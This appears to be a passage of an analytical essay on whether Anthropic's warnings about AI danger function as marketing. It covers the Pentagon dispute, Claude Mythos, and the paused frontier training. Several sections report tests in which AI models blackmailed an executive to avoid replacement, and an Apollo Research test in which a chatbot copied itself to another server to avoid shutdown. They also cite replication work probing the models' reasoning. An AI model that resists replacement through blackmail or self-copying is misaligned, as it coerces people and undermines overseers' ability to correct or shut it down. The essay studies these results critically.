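The story reached its intended audience. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ran a commentary based on the study in July 2025, which mentioned that the models had reason to think ethical strategies would fail. Some experimental evidence also suggests that such material changes minds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 people in the United States different texts about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' opinions, but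 a packet of articles on catastrophic risks, which apparently included Anthropic's study, shifted them substantially. The researchers asked about matters such as loss of control and AI's effect on society, but did not ask whether readers wanted to buy AI.

The test is peculiar as a sales pitch. Alex's job was to read a company's email and act on it without supervision, which is the kind of work that AI companies hope to sell. Anthropic ended the June study by telling customers, in effect, to trust the product less. It advised businesses to require human approval for irreversible actions and to be careful about what information they let a model see.

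The system card is also unconvincing as a boast. When testers told Opus 4 to do something harmful subtly, it consistently gave itself away. Early versions would plan terrorist attacks when prompted, and Anthropic fixed this partly by restoring some training data it had accidentally left out. Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version, advised against releasing that version. Some other leading companies avoided this sort of headline, but Fortune pointed out that they had not published full safety reports with their new models.

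Nobody seems to have published figures on whether the blackmail story gained or lost Anthropic customers. The June study can look like an attempt to limit the damage. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, noticed that Anthropic was emphasising that the problem was not unique to its models. That suspicion is reasonable, but it counts against the claim that the story was marketing, because a company has no need to spread the blame for something that is helping it. And if a high blackmail rate advertises a powerful model, the study advertised Google's model too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with Opus 4 at 96%.

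Anthropic also released its code, so others could check whether the effect was real. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran the blackmail scenario on four openly available models and got blackmail from all of them. They set out to collect runs that ended in blackmail, so their work confirms the behaviour but not the rates. By October 2026 the scenario had become a routine test for open models, and *TrustMI* (2026) includes it among several tests. The replication is not entirely independent, because Macar and colleagues worked in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, so did some of the people behind the original study.

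Macar and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from the models' written reasoning and let the model continue from that point to see whether the outcome changed. Removing sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival came first, made almost no difference. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. So the popular picture of an AI fighting for its life has little support, even though the blackmail is easy to reproduce.

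A similar objection applies to an Apollo Research test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience that the chatbot really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that a human had told it to care about its goal. Anthropic's main experiment has the same weakness. The replacement-only runs don't, because nobody gave the model a goal, and Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of them.

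Summerfield and colleagues offer an explanation for the theatrical scenarios that doesn't assume a sales motive. They argue that most people who study AI safety are genuinely worried, and that worried people tend to over-interpret signs that an AI has gone rogue, especially in a close-knit field. This fits what is known of Anthropic's staff better than the marketing argument does. It is still a reason to distrust the more dramatic interpretations, because sincere people can mislead themselves.

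Fixing the blackmail behavior may have been worth more to Anthropic commercially than the original scare. By May 2026, newspapers such as The Jerusalem Post were reporting that newer Claude models had stopped blackmailing people in tests, which suits a company that hopes customers will pay for safer AI. When Anthropic announced this result, it also said its checks could not yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

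## 2026: the Pentagon dispute, Claude Mythos and the charge of selling fear

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and by February 2026 they were in dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The dispute is a better test of Anthropic's sincerity than the blackmail study, because Anthropic risked losing money by holding out. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted a promise that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

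### Two limits and a blacklisting

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to the surveillance partly because some of it is already legal. The government can buy records of where Americans go and what they read online without a warrant, and a capable AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans. He objected to the weapons because today's models are too unreliable to pick and attack targets without a human. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle, and thought they might one day be critical to national defence. He also boasted that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that the military was using Claude to plan operations.

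This doesn't look much like selling fear. In the pitch that Castor and Gerard attributed to Altman, the seller warns that his potion is too powerful, whereas Amodei was telling a customer with a $200 million contract that the product didn't work well enough for one important purpose. Neither limit concerns human extinction, so the dispute can show that Anthropic will make sacrifices for a principle, but not that it believes in AI doom.

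The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the limits, and to label the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was essential to national security, while the second implied it was a danger. On 27 February, President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to sue, offered the military Claude at nominal cost during the changeover, and apologised for the tone of an angry leaked internal post.

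The courts have split over two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The full court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit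 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic meant what it said. But the Pentagon's successful argument about the risk of sabotage only makes sense if Anthropic's principles are more than advertising and might affect what its product does.

How much Anthropic lost by refusing is less clear. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's own estimate of billions of dollars in lost business, plus damage to its reputation before a sale of shares. But Anthropic was suing over these losses, so it had a reason to make them sound large, and in March Amodei had assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Anthropic may also have gained from the dispute. A Bloomberg headline of 2 March said that Claude had gone down amid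 "unprecedented demand", though the headline doesn't show that the dispute caused the demand. Even if it did, Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, called its terms the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted those terms.

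OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both of Anthropic's limits, adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and says the deal has more guardrails than Anthropic's. The contract language is looser than that list. It allows all lawful purposes, and bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI puts more weight on practical arrangements: the models run in the cloud and not on a weapon, OpenAI keeps its own safety filters, and staff with security clearance stay involved.

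On 2 March OpenAI added a clause against tracking Americans with commercially acquired data, the loophole Amodei had described four days earlier. OpenAI evidently took the complaint about surveillance seriously enough to amend its contract, though Lewin may be right about what Anthropic turned down. OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Gerard covered the dispute that day in a podcast episode called *Get your war on: AI chatbots in the kill chain*. Its tagline, "what if Anthropic and OpenAI were both bad", is the only indication of his opinion in open sources. One headline in the episode's source list reads "U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban". Anyone who objects to any use of chatbots in warfare has little reason to care which company wrote the better exceptions, and Amodei's own account of Claude's military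 uses would support that view. This objection is separate from the marketing argument, because a company can be sincere about its two limits and still be wrong to sell to the military.

### A model too dangerous to release

Rumours about Claude Mythos began in early April, after a leak from a website. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then confirmed it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, with extraordinary skill at attacking and defending software, and said it would not release the model to the public for fear of misuse. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing. In June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, for general use.

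In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) makes much the same argument about Anthropic that Castor and Gerard make about Altman. He endorses an explanation by Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who says the industry has made wildly overwrought claims from the beginning, many of them about how destructive its products could be. The article's subtitle presents the pitch as an offer to a hedge fund from people who can destroy the world.

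Gerard may have made the same point, but open sources don't show it. None of the episode titles in his listing for 13 to 17 April is about Mythos. The 13 April episode, on a firebomb thrown at Altman's house, has the tagline "Sam might build a nothingburger so tasty it destroys the Earth", a variation on the 2023 joke about the apocalyptic burger. Its sources include a 2019 headline about an OpenAI text generator "considered too dangerous to release". So he was still applying the joke to Altman six days after Anthropic published the Mythos system card.

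The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for large language models, uses that text generator, GPT-2, as his main example. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all worked on the GPT-2 announcement before they founded Anthropic. He says they have used the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." Anthropic frightened the press in April, its valuation rose sharply, and in June it added some guardrails and put the model on sale.

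The precedent is a good one, since OpenAI held back GPT-2 over fears of fake news and spam, released it in full nine months later, and no disaster followed. But the rise in valuation proves little, because investors would also pay more for a company that had built an excellent model and said nothing frightening about it. "Some guardrails" also understates what changed. Two security specialists writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, tried to use Fable for security work and "rapidly hit a wall". If the danger in April was that strangers would use the model to break into computers, it was reasonable to release a version in June that refuses much of that work.

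Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The technology newsletter Stratechery thought the administration was very likely wrong about Fable, but held Anthropic responsible for the problem. In 2023 Castor and Gerard had remarked that nobody was supposed to take Altman at his word and shut OpenAI down. The government did something like that to part of Anthropic's business for nearly three weeks, although the Pentagon dispute makes its motives hard to judge.

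### Who is supposed to be buying?

Anthropic's critics agree that its warnings serve its interests, but disagree about how. David Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering in 2025, thought the warnings were meant to persuade regulators to adopt rules that would hold back competitors. Within months, the administration he advised blacklisted Anthropic, which counts against his theory.

Marcus thinks the audience is the press and, through it, investors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the lack of evidence. In a remark quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*, she called the Mythos announcement a marketing post with "purposely vague language", and she too suspected that Anthropic wanted more investment, without scrutiny. Her charge is the most useful of the three because Anthropic could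 answer it by publishing details that outsiders can check.

Khlaaf had made a nearly opposite charge in February, when Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. In comments reposted by the AI Now Institute, she said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, because safety no longer suited its interests. She also thought Anthropic had always focused its policies too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals had already used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data.

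The two charges are compatible only if promising restraint and advertising danger are different kinds of marketing. They probably are, since they appeal to different customers. But a critic who accepts both charges can explain Anthropic's statements as marketing whether the company sounds more worried or less, and so needs some other way to test that explanation.

In August Amodei replied to complaints about the company's messaging (quoted in Willison, 2026). He agreed that the public dislikes AI but doubted that warnings from people like him are the main cause. He blamed decades of lost trust in companies, governments and the technology industry. He rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign" about AI's benefits, saying that most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive and that what will work is curing it. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that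 they hadn't yet delivered.

This doesn't answer Marcus or Khlaaf, and Amodei may not have meant it to. He was defending his warnings against the charge that they put people off AI. If that charge is right, the warnings can't also be a good way to sell AI to the general public, though they could still attract investors.

### The gravestones

A month earlier, Anthropic had run a real advertisement about the dangers of AI during a World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes the commercial, which opens with a burning house. A voice asks whether AI can be trusted, over what looks like surveillance footage with software scanning faces in a crowd. Another voice asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the ad cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions."

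Viewers mocked it. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire, which was brave of him, given his own record of warnings.

Anthropic does use its fears in its marketing, since it paid to put them in front of a football audience. But the commercial encourages viewers to trust Anthropic for asking the hard questions, rather than to infer that anything so deadly must be clever. An accompanying announcement said it was Anthropic's job to address those questions. Landymore also reads the commercial as a bid for trust, in which Anthropic puts on a concerned face to persuade people that it is one of the good guys.

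The Stratechery article *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the more interesting suspicion that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the government. On this view sincerity is the problem, because people who are sure they are the responsible ones can justify almost any commercial decision, including building the next model, as necessary to keep less responsible people from winning. Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic show how natural that thought is, though he at least worried about it.

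### Is the technology weak?

Castor and Gerard's separate claim that the technology is feeble now has plenty of outside evidence against it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to beat its small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without human help in every completed run. The test conditions favoured the models because nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168.

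The other case is HAWK, a digital signature method that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers and become a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Anthropic has an interest in promoting Claude, but HAWK's designers had good reason to dispute the attack. They withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

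Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists other outside reports on Mythos, including one on the browser Firefox with a note that April brought more security bugs than the previous 15 months combined. A report on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more modestly titled *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*. Khlaaf had reason to complain of vagueness in April, but by the summer outsiders had plenty of material they could check.

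So "scaled-up autocomplete" is no longer a very informative description of what these systems can do, and Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos was at least plausible. This doesn't refute the claim that warnings sell, since an accurate warning can still be good advertising.

There is at least one documented case of a Mythos warning impressing someone. Forrest, in *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, an article for lawyers, consigns talk of "AI hype" to the dustbin of history. Forrest's sufficient reason is that a model now exists that is too powerful for public release. That is exactly the inference Castor and Gerard said people would draw, from danger to power, and the 2023 posts had no example of anyone drawing it. Forrest was right about the power, as it turned out. But the decision to withhold the model was doing the persuading, and it would have persuaded just as well if Mythos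 had been another GPT-2. (Forrest is also a lawyer writing a column, not a customer signing a contract.)

### What Anthropic gave up

Where acting on its warnings was expensive, Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed.

The worst item is the RSP, whose central pledge was that Anthropic would not go ahead with more dangerous models until it had matching safety measures. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February, when stronger models were close. There are honest reasons to do this, since a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a rival that cares less about safety. But those reasons applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge and got a good deal of credit for it. Khlaaf said Anthropic dropped it to show it was "open for business". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic letting the Pentagon blacklist it the same month rather than give up two exceptions, though a company that refuses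 one customer might well want all the others.

Besides the Pentagon dispute, the best evidence against Gerard's charge came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

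The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay therefore does almost nothing directly for safety. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate doesn't show that the delay is only a gesture, because it leaves out what Anthropic loses. Six weeks could set back a company in a close race, though nobody outside Anthropic seems to know how much. The release pause looks less damaging for now, because the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier and can keep selling it.

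The timing can also be read two ways. Anthropic had filed to go public on 26 October. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason not to announce that its next product will be late, which makes the delay look sincere. But it also has a reason to look like the responsible firm in a frightening industry, and a six-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice for that reputation. Anthropic's founders are unusually free to choose, since the planned share structure gives public investors almost no control.

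Marcus at least made a testable prediction. In June he wrote that Anthropic had called for the option of a pause but would probably never in a million years use it unilaterally, or while China was still competing. About five months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run while China was still competing. Marcus could fairly reply that a six-week delay to one model is not the pause he meant.
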